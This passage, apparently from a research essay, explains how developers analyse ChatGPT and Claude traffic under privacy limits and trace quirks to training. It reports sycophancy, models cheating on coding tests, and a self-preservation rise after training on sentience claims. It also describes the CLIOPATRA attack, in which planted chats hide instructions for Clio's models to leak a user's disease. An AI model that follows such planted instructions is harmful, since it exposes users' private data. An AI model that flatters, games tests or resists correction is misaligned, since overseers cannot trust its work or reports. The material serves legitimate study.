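Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tried to extract a user's private information through Clio. They built a local copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus a synthetic medical chat from a target user. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the disease. The attacker writes a chat that mentions these facts, so that it will land in the same cluster as the target's chat, and hides instructions in it for Clio's models to name the disease in the cluster's description. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies, so the cluster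 appears in the results only if it includes the target's chat.

With Claude models running the pipeline, the best version of the attack named the right disease for 39 of 100 targets. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded for 22. With Qwen models, the attack succeeded for 81. An attacker who answered only when a matching cluster appeared gave 17 answers against the Claude pipeline, all of them correct. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, Clio's privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease.

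The attack gets harder as the dataset grows. With 100,000 conversations, it revealed the disease of only 2% of targets in the Claude pipeline, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers the attack impractical against real traffic because an outsider would not know the study's question or dates, and the random sample would have to include the planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. On this evidence, the difficulty of getting enough planted chats into the sample protects users more than the filters do.

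Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London try for two weeks to identify users in the pilot's results. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. They worked from finished clusters, so their result provides little evidence about planted chats.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows or does. A randomized procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one conversation, and any set *E* of possible outputs,

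Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

If *ε* and *δ* are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the conversation, so it reveals almost nothing about the conversation. With *δ* = 0, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.04 when *ε* is 0.04 and at most 55 when *ε* is 4.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a tool like Clio with this guarantee. Urania adds random noise when it places the cluster centers and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. For each sampled conversation, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list, and software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes a cluster's description receives only the most common keywords.

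The noise removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of a simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's output. Coverage was 91% without noise, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest, which still had an *ε* of at least 4. Descriptions can still read well when most of the topics are missing. A language model that compared individual descriptions preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time.

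The noise helped against the *CLIOPATRA* attack even at settings too weak for normal use. At an *ε* of 25, 15% to 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, depending on the models in the pipeline, compared with 100% against Clio. At an *ε* of 50, the range was 58% to 100%.

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for a user with hundreds of them. Razeghi's method can protect a user's whole history by limiting how much each user contributes to the totals.

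Google has used Urania on real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about generating and editing images, with a total *ε* of at most 0.04. They also used a word search with a privacy guarantee to count how often users mentioned particular artists.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when counting a known behavior than when discovering a new one. One conversation can change a count of conversations by at most 1, so the standard method, adding Laplace noise, uses noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 1.4 when *ε* is 1. If a behavior occurs in 35 of 100,000 conversations, ordinary sampling variation has a standard deviation of about 6, so the added noise would hardly matter. A company could publish a breakdown like the goblin one, with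 absolute counts, and still give its users a formal privacy guarantee.

### What privacy costs an investigation

Minimum cluster sizes hide rare behaviors in small slices of traffic. Suppose a behavior occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, and the slice has 2.5% of the traffic, which was the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses. A sample of 250,000 conversations, as in Anthropic's pilot, would include 6,250 from the slice and about two cases of the behavior. With a minimum cluster size of 50 conversations, as Tucker-Ray and colleagues used, those two cases would not appear in the results.

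The developer would need to sample about 5.7 million conversations to expect 50 cases in the slice. This would cost less than $3,000 at Clio's 2024 prices. The obstacle is that k-means would also have to put all 50 cases in one cluster, and it is more likely to scatter them by topic. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying rare behaviors. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially to improve privacy, which will hide more of these behaviors.

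*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a size threshold on 3,000 synthetic conversations. Mehta planted fake email addresses and other traceable strings in the conversations, then grouped the conversations into clusters. When the cluster descriptions quoted example conversations, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier. Together, these two steps stopped every leak, but the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, which made the test easy.

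The same threshold cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, but the number of planted strings in the conversations behind them fell by only 7%, so the discarded clusters were mostly small. An investigator using a threshold like this loses few conversations but many *kinds* of conversation, possibly including new quirks, which are likely to start out as small clusters.

Investigators also can't check examples. When OpenAI's staff searched training data for goblins, they could see that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which they couldn't have learned from only a cluster title and a total. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check their classifications against the conversations, so they treat their results as directions and rough rankings rather than precise rates.

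### When the grader is wrong

Grader errors can hide a large difference between two slices. A grader's sensitivity is the proportion of real cases that it catches. Its specificity is the proportion of clean responses that it correctly passes. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and raises 50 false alarms per 100,000 clean responses, which is a specificity of 99.95%. Here is what it would report for two invented slices:

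| Per 100,000 responses | Slice A | Slice B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 35 | 11 | 3.2 |
| True cases that the grader catches | 31.5 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Measured rate | 81 | 60 | 1.4 |

The behavior is three times as common in slice A, but the measured rates differ only 1.4-fold. False alarms cause this discrepancy because they add the same amount to both measured rates. Missed cases don't cause it, since the grader misses the same proportion in both slices.

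For common behaviors the effect is negligible. This grader would measure the sixfold difference in the invented tutoring example as 5.7-fold.

If the developer knows the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*, it can correct the measured rate. With a true rate *p*, the measured rate *m* is

*m* = *Se* · *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

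Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. For slice A, it gives (0.000815 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1), which is 0.00035, or 35 per 100,000. For slice B, it gives 11 per 100,000.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of specificity. If the developer estimated that the grader raised 40 false alarms per 100,000 instead of 50, the corrected rates would be 46 and 22, a twofold difference. With an estimate of 55, they would be 29 and 5, more than a fivefold difference. To estimate the false alarm rate to within about 5 per 100,000, the developer would have to run the grader on roughly 200,000 responses already known to be clean.

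Published scores for graders often don't help. Sheahan reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the proportion of flagged items that are real cases. Precision depends on how common the behavior is, and Sheahan's test set deliberately contained more bad behavior than real traffic does. The invented grader above would have an F1 of about 0.95 on a test set where half the responses were bad, but 0.54 in slice A, because most of the responses it flagged there would be clean.

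Checking only the flagged responses takes less work. In the example, about 39% of the flags in slice A are real, compared with 17% in slice B. Multiplying each slice's measured rate by its precision gives the 31.5 and 9.9 true cases that the grader caught, which recovers the threefold ratio. Reading 200 flagged responses from each slice would place the ratio between about 2.2 and 4.5, which is enough to show that the difference is real. But someone would have to read 400 private conversations, or a stronger model would have to read them and would make errors of its own.

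Both corrections can fail if the grader's error rates differ between slices. Suppose the behavior is equally common in two slices, at 11 per 100,000, but the grader raises 50 false alarms per 100,000 in one and 100 in the other, perhaps because it mistakes a playful tone for the behavior. The measured rates would be about 60 and 110, and the developer might look for a training component to explain a difference that doesn't exist. Checking the flagged responses in each slice would expose these false alarms, but not a difference in how many cases the grader misses.

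Anthropic's safety classifiers made uneven errors of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare the classifiers' flags with Claude's own ratings of how concerning each conversation was. Averaged by cluster, the two correlated fairly well (0.71). But the classifiers wrongly flagged conversations about résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation. Before trusting a difference between slices, a developer can compare any two graders in the same way, starting with the clusters where the graders disagree.

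## What does a high rate in one group of conversations show?

The 27-fold rate of "goblin" mentions under the Nerdy personality is a comparison with all ChatGPT traffic, including Nerdy itself. It divides Nerdy's share of the mentions by its share of the responses, using OpenAI's percentages:

66.7 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 27.

To compare Nerdy with the rest of the traffic, the investigator divides again by the same ratio for everything else, which had 33.3% of the mentions and 97.5% of the responses:

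(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78.

The 78 is the better measure of how different Nerdy responses were. The 27 understates the difference because Nerdy's own goblin mentions raise the overall rate. The size of the slice also limits how high this second ratio can go. A slice with 2.5% of the responses can have at most 40 times the overall rate, which happens when it contains every mention, and a slice with half the responses can have at most twice the overall rate. The 27 is still useful for deciding where to sample, because a batch of Nerdy responses would have about 27 times as many goblin mentions as a random batch of the same size.

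Neither multiple accounts for the third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy, which limits what a fix to the setting alone could achieve.

The gap between Nerdy and the rest seems to have been new. According to PC Gamer's figures, mentions grew 39.8-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under Default from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If those figures compare rates, and Default is representative of everything outside Nerdy, the 78-fold ratio in GPT-5.4 would have been about 78 × 1.6 ÷ 39.8 ≈ 3 in GPT-5.2. A playful system prompt could easily produce a threefold difference on its own, so the same breakdown a few months earlier might not have led anyone to suspect the reward.

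### When the overall rate moves and no slice does

Suppose a model uses a pet phrase in 5% of responses in a role-play mode and in 1% of responses everywhere else. If role-play grows from 10% to 30% of the traffic, the overall rate rises from 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4% to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 2.2%, even though the model has not changed.

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate this kind of change from a change in behavior. Let *w*ₖ be slice *k*'s share of the traffic and *r*ₖ its rate, with a prime for the later period. The change in the overall rate *R* is then

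*R*′ − *R* = Σₖ ½(*r*ₖ + *r*′ₖ)(*w*′ₖ − *w*ₖ) + Σₖ ½(*w*ₖ + *w*′ₖ)(*r*′ₖ − *r*ₖ).

The first sum is the part of the change due to the mix of traffic, and the second is the part due to rates within slices. In the role-play example, the mix part is 5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, which is the entire rise. If the role-play rate had also risen from 5% to 6%, the overall rate would have reached 2.5%, and the formula would give 0.9 points for the mix and 0.2 for the rates.

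The averages in the formula are a convention. With the earlier period as the standard, the same 1.1-point rise splits into 0.8 points from the change in mix, 0.1 from the change in rates and 0.2 from the two changing together, so a developer should state which version it used. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the calculation needs only proportions, not individual records, so a developer could run it on the totals from a privacy-preserving tool like Clio.

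A shift in the mix can even reverse a trend. In this version of the example, the new model uses the phrase less in both slices:

| Slice | Old share of traffic | Old rate | New share of traffic | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10% | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Everything else | 90% | 1% | 70% | 0.9% |
| All traffic | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 1.83% |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. A developer who watched only the total would look for a component that made the phrase more common, even though the new model uses it less in both slices. *Explaining the "Why" (2026)* works through a famous case in which a university admitted 30% of its female applicants and 45% of its male ones. The gap arose because women and men applied to different departments at different rates.

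The formula removes only the effect of the properties the developer chose to split the traffic by. If role-play users moved from fantasy to horror, and the model used the phrase more often in horror, the change would appear as a higher rate within role-play unless the developer also split the traffic by genre.

### Rare behaviors and long searches

Finer slices help with that problem but contain fewer responses. Suppose a developer divides 6 million responses into 300 equal slices, and a behavior occurs at a rate of 10 per 100,000 in each. Each slice of 20,000 responses then has 2 cases on average. If the cases are independent, the probability of finding exactly *k* cases in a slice is close to 2^*k* · *e*^−2 / *k*! (the Poisson distribution). By chance alone, about 41 slices would have no cases, about 16 would have five or more, and one or two would probably have at least seven. A slice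 with seven cases would appear to have 3.5 times the average rate, and an investigator who knew the training pipeline well could probably think of a component that would explain it.

The problem gets worse when the investigator also searches many words. Fifty words in 300 slices make 15,000 comparisons, and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time would produce about 750 false leads. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so a result counts only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 300,000 comparisons. A slice that would average 2 cases by chance would then need at least 12. If the behavior were really three times as common in that slice, it would average 6 cases and reach 12 only about 2% of the time, so the correction would remove nearly all real effects of that size along with the false leads.

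It's usually better to treat the search results as guesses and test them on fresh data. The developer writes down the slice, the behavior, the grader and the expected direction for each guess, then counts only cases of that behavior in that slice, using conversations that weren't part of the search. With 16 candidate slices, it could grade 200,000 new responses from each. A slice with the average rate would have about 20 cases, give or take 4 or 5, and a slice with triple the rate would have about 60.

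The fresh conversations should come from different users. One person who loves goblins can add a dozen mentions to a small slice, and would do so again in the second sample. The developer should also report the new rate instead of the old one. The search picked slices for their high counts, so the original rates tend to be too high.

The goblin finding isn't a chance result turned up by a search. OpenAI had been counting the word for months before it broke the traffic down by personality, and a 78-fold ratio in traffic as large as ChatGPT's isn't noise.

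### How far a trained habit spreads

Even a real concentration points to a training component only if the habit remains more common in the condition where the developer trained it. If the goblin habit had spread completely, and nothing else had made Nerdy responses different, Nerdy would have had 2.5% of the mentions, and the breakdown would not have pointed OpenAI to Nerdy's training.

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues cover nearly the whole range between confinement and complete spread. Besides goblins, they trained models to be sycophantic (to confirm a user's wrong answer) and to cheat on coding tasks by writing code that passes only the visible tests. These are the rates under the system prompt used in training and the averages under other prompts:

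| Habit and training prompt | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, specific prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% | 160 |
| Cheating, specific prompts | 78.0% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| Sycophancy, specific prompts | 67.1% | 46.1% | 1.5 |
| Goblins, "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% | 1.4 |
| Cheating, "You are a helpful assistant" | 69.0% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

In the last row, a breakdown by system prompt wouldn't help a developer find the source of the cheating. The table also suggests that an odd word is easier to trace than a serious fault like cheating or sycophancy, at least when the developer trained the model under a distinctive prompt. That's a little discouraging, since developers most need to trace the serious faults.

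Zhao and colleagues also deliberately changed how far the habits spread to other prompts. They first used 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to train a model to respond under the opening line of the Nerdy prompt as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it each habit under that line. The gap between the Nerdy line and other prompts shrank from 18.5 percentage points to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. A developer that keeps its optional personalities close to the default may therefore find their side effects harder to trace.

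Habits can spread across topics as well as prompts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. Sycophancy learned from legal or medical questions appeared at nearly the same rate in answers about finance, security and sport. A developer who trained a model on a sycophantic legal dataset would therefore see sycophancy across topics, and a breakdown by topic would give the developer no reason to suspect that dataset.

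Unsafe advice spread less completely, and how far it spread depended on which layers the researchers trained. It generally carried over to other subjects less when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated the first three. They saw no such difference for sycophancy.

Some behaviors are so closely tied to a cue that the usual ways of grouping conversations miss them. Earlier work had found that training a model on insecure code alone makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave such answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the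 code data.

That is a ratio of more than 50, but the developer would see it only by grouping conversations by an obscure formatting instruction. If 0.5% of the traffic included such instructions, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A breakdown by product or personality might show nothing unusual.

A slice can also show what triggers a behavior without showing which training data caused it. *Story Imprinting (2026)* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after someone insults them. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained without those 100 stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. An investigator who sliced by the user's tone would find the problem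 quickly, but might then spend weeks examining training dialogues with rude users, even though the source was fiction with no AI in it.

The same researchers found that a persona picks up traits more readily from characters who resemble it. From stories with both helpful and dismissive characters, the default assistant mostly adopted the helpful characters' quirks, while an unhelpful persona mostly adopted the dismissive characters'. So one set of stories could give two personas different quirks, and a developer might wrongly look for two separate causes.

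### Can developers predict the spread?

If a developer could predict where each component's effects would appear, it could compare those predictions with the pattern in its traffic. Mukherjee and colleagues found a fairly regular relationship for spread between subjects. Across models and most training settings, the rate *p*₁ in the training subject and the rate *p*₂ in another subject roughly follow

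Φ⁻¹(*p*₂) = *α* + *β* · Φ⁻¹(*p*₁),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 16% about −1 and 2.3% about −2). The researchers fitted *α* and *β* for each pair of subjects on some models, then predicted the rates for a model they had left out. The median *R*², the proportion of variation that the predictions explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

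The formula also shows why a rate ratio is a poor measure of how far a habit spreads. On a hypothetical line with *α* = −1 and *β* = 1, a habit that occurs at a rate of 50% in the training subject would occur at 16% in the other subject, a ratio of about 3. If weaker training produced a rate of 16% in the training subject, the rate in the other subject would be 2.3%, a ratio of about 7. The ratio makes the weaker habit look more localized even though both models lie on the same line.

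Training on one trait can also change other traits, and those changes are harder to predict. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three models toward each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or spitefulness. They used system prompts, a few examples in the prompt, SFT and reinforcement learning, and measured all 24 traits each time. The average shift in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the shift in the target trait.

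Some of these side effects would mislead an investigator who judged datasets by their names. SFT on cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' scale. A developer looking for the source of that harmful compliance might not think to check its cooperation data. SFT on claims of sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

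Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to forecast the side effects of SFT. Running the same training on other models worked best, giving forecasts that had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the observed shifts. Asking for the trait in a system prompt takes much less compute and reached 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, given descriptions of the traits and the tests, reached about 0.35.

A forecast that ignored the target trait and used the average shift caused by training on the other traits also reached 0.58. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, came to care less about the user and refuse fewer harmful requests under many kinds of training, and its changes mostly moved it back toward its base model. It also moved in those directions, though less, when the researchers trained it on data meant to teach no particular trait. So if a model becomes less caring after a new training stage, the content of that stage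 may have little to do with it. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern.

A component's description is a particularly poor guide to its side effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, fine-tuned four base models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one changed the other. The best method, which used the model's internal activations on examples of each value, reached 0.45, while a perfect method of this kind could have reached about 0.89. Picking the reward that sounds related to the quirk from a list would probably work about as badly as comparing descriptions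 did.

Predictions from one model may also fail to carry over in detail to the next. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person. They measured how training strengthened or weakened the effect of 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk, in seven pairs of open models. Then they used the pattern from one pair to predict the pattern in another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 transfers, these predictions were less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every attribute's effect equally. They describe persona effects as predictable but not transferable between models.

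This does not necessarily contradict Hunter and colleagues' 0.71, because two models can agree on which traits shift most and still differ in the details, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether the details helped. They also found that after the prompts were reworded, measuring the pattern again beat reusing the old one in all six model pairs they tested. A developer that rewrites a personality's system prompt should therefore measure how the new prompt affects each behavior before treating a change in that slice as a sign of training.

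## Could the users explain the difference?

ChatGPT users chose the Nerdy personality themselves, and people who want a nerdy assistant probably ask about different things than people who want a businesslike one. Some of the difference between Nerdy responses and the rest could therefore come from the users. Users also choose their own features, models and topics, and this self-selection means that slices of traffic differ in who is in them and what they ask.

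### How a user's taste reaches the model's output

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagram for a personality setting, arrows run from the user's taste to the setting they choose, the questions they ask and their later replies. All three have arrows to the model's output, which has an arrow to the user's next reply.

The developer wants to measure the setting's effect on the output, but a user's taste affects both. A fan of fantasy games might choose Nerdy and then ask for help designing a dungeon, and the model would mention goblins because the dungeon has goblins in it. Taste is therefore a confounder, and it would make goblins more common under Nerdy even if the setting did nothing.

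This problem is easier to handle with language models than in medicine, where a patient's general health affects both the treatment they choose and how well they recover. A user's taste can affect the model's output only through the model's input, which consists of messages, files, memories and custom instructions. So if a developer can find conversations whose inputs are identical except for the setting, taste can't explain a difference in the outputs, and the developer doesn't need to know anything about the users' personalities. But hardly any two conversations match beyond the first message.

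The developer can still work out how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the whole difference. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues did this in 1959, when critics suggested that something other than smoking caused smokers' lung cancer. Suppose the Nerdy setting had no effect, and the 78-fold goblin ratio arose only because Nerdy users more often had a certain kind of conversation. By Cornfield's rule, that kind of conversation would have to be at least 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere, so it could make up at most 1.3% of the other traffic. Playful conversations are surely more common than that. Conversations about fantasy games might be rare enough, but if they made up, say, 0.5% of other traffic, they would have to make up at least 39% of Nerdy conversations. Users' tastes probably contributed to the goblin ratio, but they are very unlikely to account for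 all of it.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Smaller differences are much easier to explain by self-selection. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a difference of more ordinary size. Anthropic sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, with the rest in smaller domains such as parenting and spirituality.

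A grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each conversation for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Anthropic focused on relationships because that domain had the most sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total by its percentages (0.12 × 25 ÷ 9).

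When Anthropic looked for the reason, it noticed that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. It would be natural to conclude that relationship advice is more sycophantic because its users argue more. If pushback has the same effect in every domain, the expected rates are:

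- Relationships: 0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 10.9%
- Other domains: 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% ≈ 10.4%

More frequent pushback therefore explains about half a percentage point. The actual gap is 16 points between relationships and the overall rate, or about 18 points between relationships and everything else.

Anthropic rounded its figures, so the half point could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 18% and 9% imply an overall rate of about 10%, and rounding alone can't bring that down to 9%. Anthropic may have averaged the domains differently or used slightly different sets of conversations. Both problems are far too small to explain a gap of over 15 points.

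Pushback might have a stronger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere. But for this to explain the whole gap, Claude would have to be sycophantic in about 85% of relationship conversations with pushback. Since its rate after pushback averages 18% across all domains, the rate in the other domains would then be only about 5%. Arguing with Claude about money or health would therefore have to make it *less* sycophantic.

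Something else about relationship conversations must matter more. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when it hears only one side of a story. Claude hears only one side in most relationship conversations, whether or not the user argues. Anthropic could check this explanation by measuring sycophancy in one-sided stories about other topics, such as complaints about a boss. If Claude were sycophantic in about 25% of those too, the one-sidedness would explain the behavior better than the topic does.

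### When the model provokes the pushback

Even the half point is hard to interpret, because pushback depends on the model as well as the user. According to early results from the Oxford team in Anthropic's pilot, users pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. If Claude agrees with a user immediately, the user has nothing to push back against. The model's first answer can therefore affect its later ones through pushback, and adjusting for pushback can then give the wrong result.

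Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to two models, one gentle and one blunt. Half the users are insistent and push back against either model. The other half are easygoing and push back only against the blunt one. When users push back, both models give in to 30% of the insistent ones and 10% of the easygoing ones. When users don't push back, both models are sycophantic 4% of the time.

| | Gentle model | Blunt model |
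|---|---|---|
| Conversations with pushback | 50% | 100% |
| Sycophancy in conversations with pushback | 30% | 20% |
| Sycophancy overall | 17% | 20% |

The blunt model is more sycophantic overall because its first answers draw more pushback, and it sometimes gives in. But if an investigator compared only conversations with pushback, it would look *less* sycophantic, by 10 points. That comparison leaves out the fact that the blunt model draws more pushback. It also compares different groups of users, even though the developer assigned the models at random, because the gentle model gets pushback only from insistent users, while the blunt model also gets it from easygoing ones.

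Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, describe this problem for experiments in which people talk to chatbots. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down and the troll escalates it, so the two have very different conversations under the same condition. A person's traits shape their replies, and the chatbot's later messages depend on those replies. Random assignment identifies the effect of getting the rude chatbot, but not the effect of a rude message ten turns later.

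Part of the difference between 18% and 9% may also come from how Anthropic defined and measured sycophancy. The grader considers whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that test if someone challenges it.

The safest properties to adjust for are those fixed before the model answers, such as the opening message, the date and the type of account.

### The new training data

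Anthropic used its findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified ways that users push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created synthetic relationship scenarios based on them. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave.

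Anthropic then ran a stress test on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. It chose guidance conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave each new model part of the conversation as if the earlier answers were its own, and graded the next response. The test is hard because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and both new models improved on guidance overall.

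A change in users can't explain this result if the models all continued the same conversations. But the choice of conversations may exaggerate the improvement. For example, two models might each be sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but in unrelated ones. If the test used conversations chosen because the older model was sycophantic in them, the newer model would be sycophantic in only about 10% of them, while the older one would probably be sycophantic again in many. The newer model would look much better without being less sycophantic overall.

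Anthropic acknowledges that "without a counterfactual we can't make causal claims" about how much the new data contributed, since many other things changed between the models. The improvement in other domains makes the cause harder to identify. If only relationship advice had improved, the relationship data would be the obvious explanation. A general improvement could mean that the effect of the relationship data carried over to other topics, but it could also have come from any other change that made the new models less sycophantic.

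### Who gets into the data

The stress test used only conversations that people had chosen to share. This kind of selection can create a difference between slices that doesn't exist in the full traffic. Suppose a behavior occurs in 10% of responses in two slices. Users in one slice love it and send feedback on 4% of responses that show it, but only 1% of those that don't. Users in the other slice send feedback on 1% of responses either way. In the feedback data, the behavior would appear in 31% of responses from the first slice and 10% from the second.

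Consent settings and excluded products can also distort a sample. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

Consent rules also vary between companies and over time. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's policy until September 2025 was to train on chats only if the user had opted in. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to do so. These rules concern training, but a developer may draw its research samples from the same users. If the rules change between two model releases, the sampled users may change along with the model.

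Even a random sample depends on whether the developer samples outputs or conversations. Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's outputs for some analyses, keeping the latest one from each conversation, and sampled whole conversations for others. If the sample is a small part of the traffic, sampling outputs makes a conversation with 20 responses about 20 times as likely to be included as a conversation with one. Pushback requires at least a second user message, so it would look more common in a sample of outputs. The guidance study's filter for unique users reduces the influence of people who use Claude every day. An investigator who compared rates from these samples could easily mistake a difference in sampling for a difference between models.

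### Voice mode on the platform and in a trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared users' own choices with random assignment in a joint project on emotional use of ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, first ran 25 graders on 398,707 conversations from late 2024 to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most cues were 3 to 10 times as frequent in voice conversations as in text.

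OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode uses a speech model that processes audio directly, while the older Standard Voice Mode transcribes the user's speech, sends it to a text model and reads the answer aloud. In the platform data, the older mode had slightly *more* emotional cues, which is a hint against the speech model's training as a cause.

In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. They concluded that people who want emotional engagement "self-select into using voice".

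*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial, in which text was the most emotional mode overall. For the average participant, 47% of ChatGPT's messages were empathetic in text, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. The two voices used the same kind of speech model with different system prompts. So changing only the system prompt, with no new training, made empathetic messages about one and a half times as common with the engaging voice as with the neutral one.

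Self-selection is probably the main reason the platform data and the trial disagree, but the trial can't establish how much of the original difference self-selection explains. The text group had ordinary ChatGPT, while both voice groups had custom system prompts, so nobody was assigned the default voice mode. Participants in the voice groups could also still use text. Many participants had to discuss assigned topics, and nearly 70% had never used voice mode. Of the 2,539 people OpenAI and MIT recruited, those who disliked their assigned mode may have been more likely to drop out.

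The trial is also a real example of adjusting for something that the treatment changed. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues controlled for daily use in their main analysis and found that the voice groups ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. But six minutes a day was typical for the engaging voice and well above average for text. Holding time fixed therefore compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who may have differed in ways that the questionnaires missed. Comparing the assigned groups without adjusting for use would avoid this problem.

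### A/B tests

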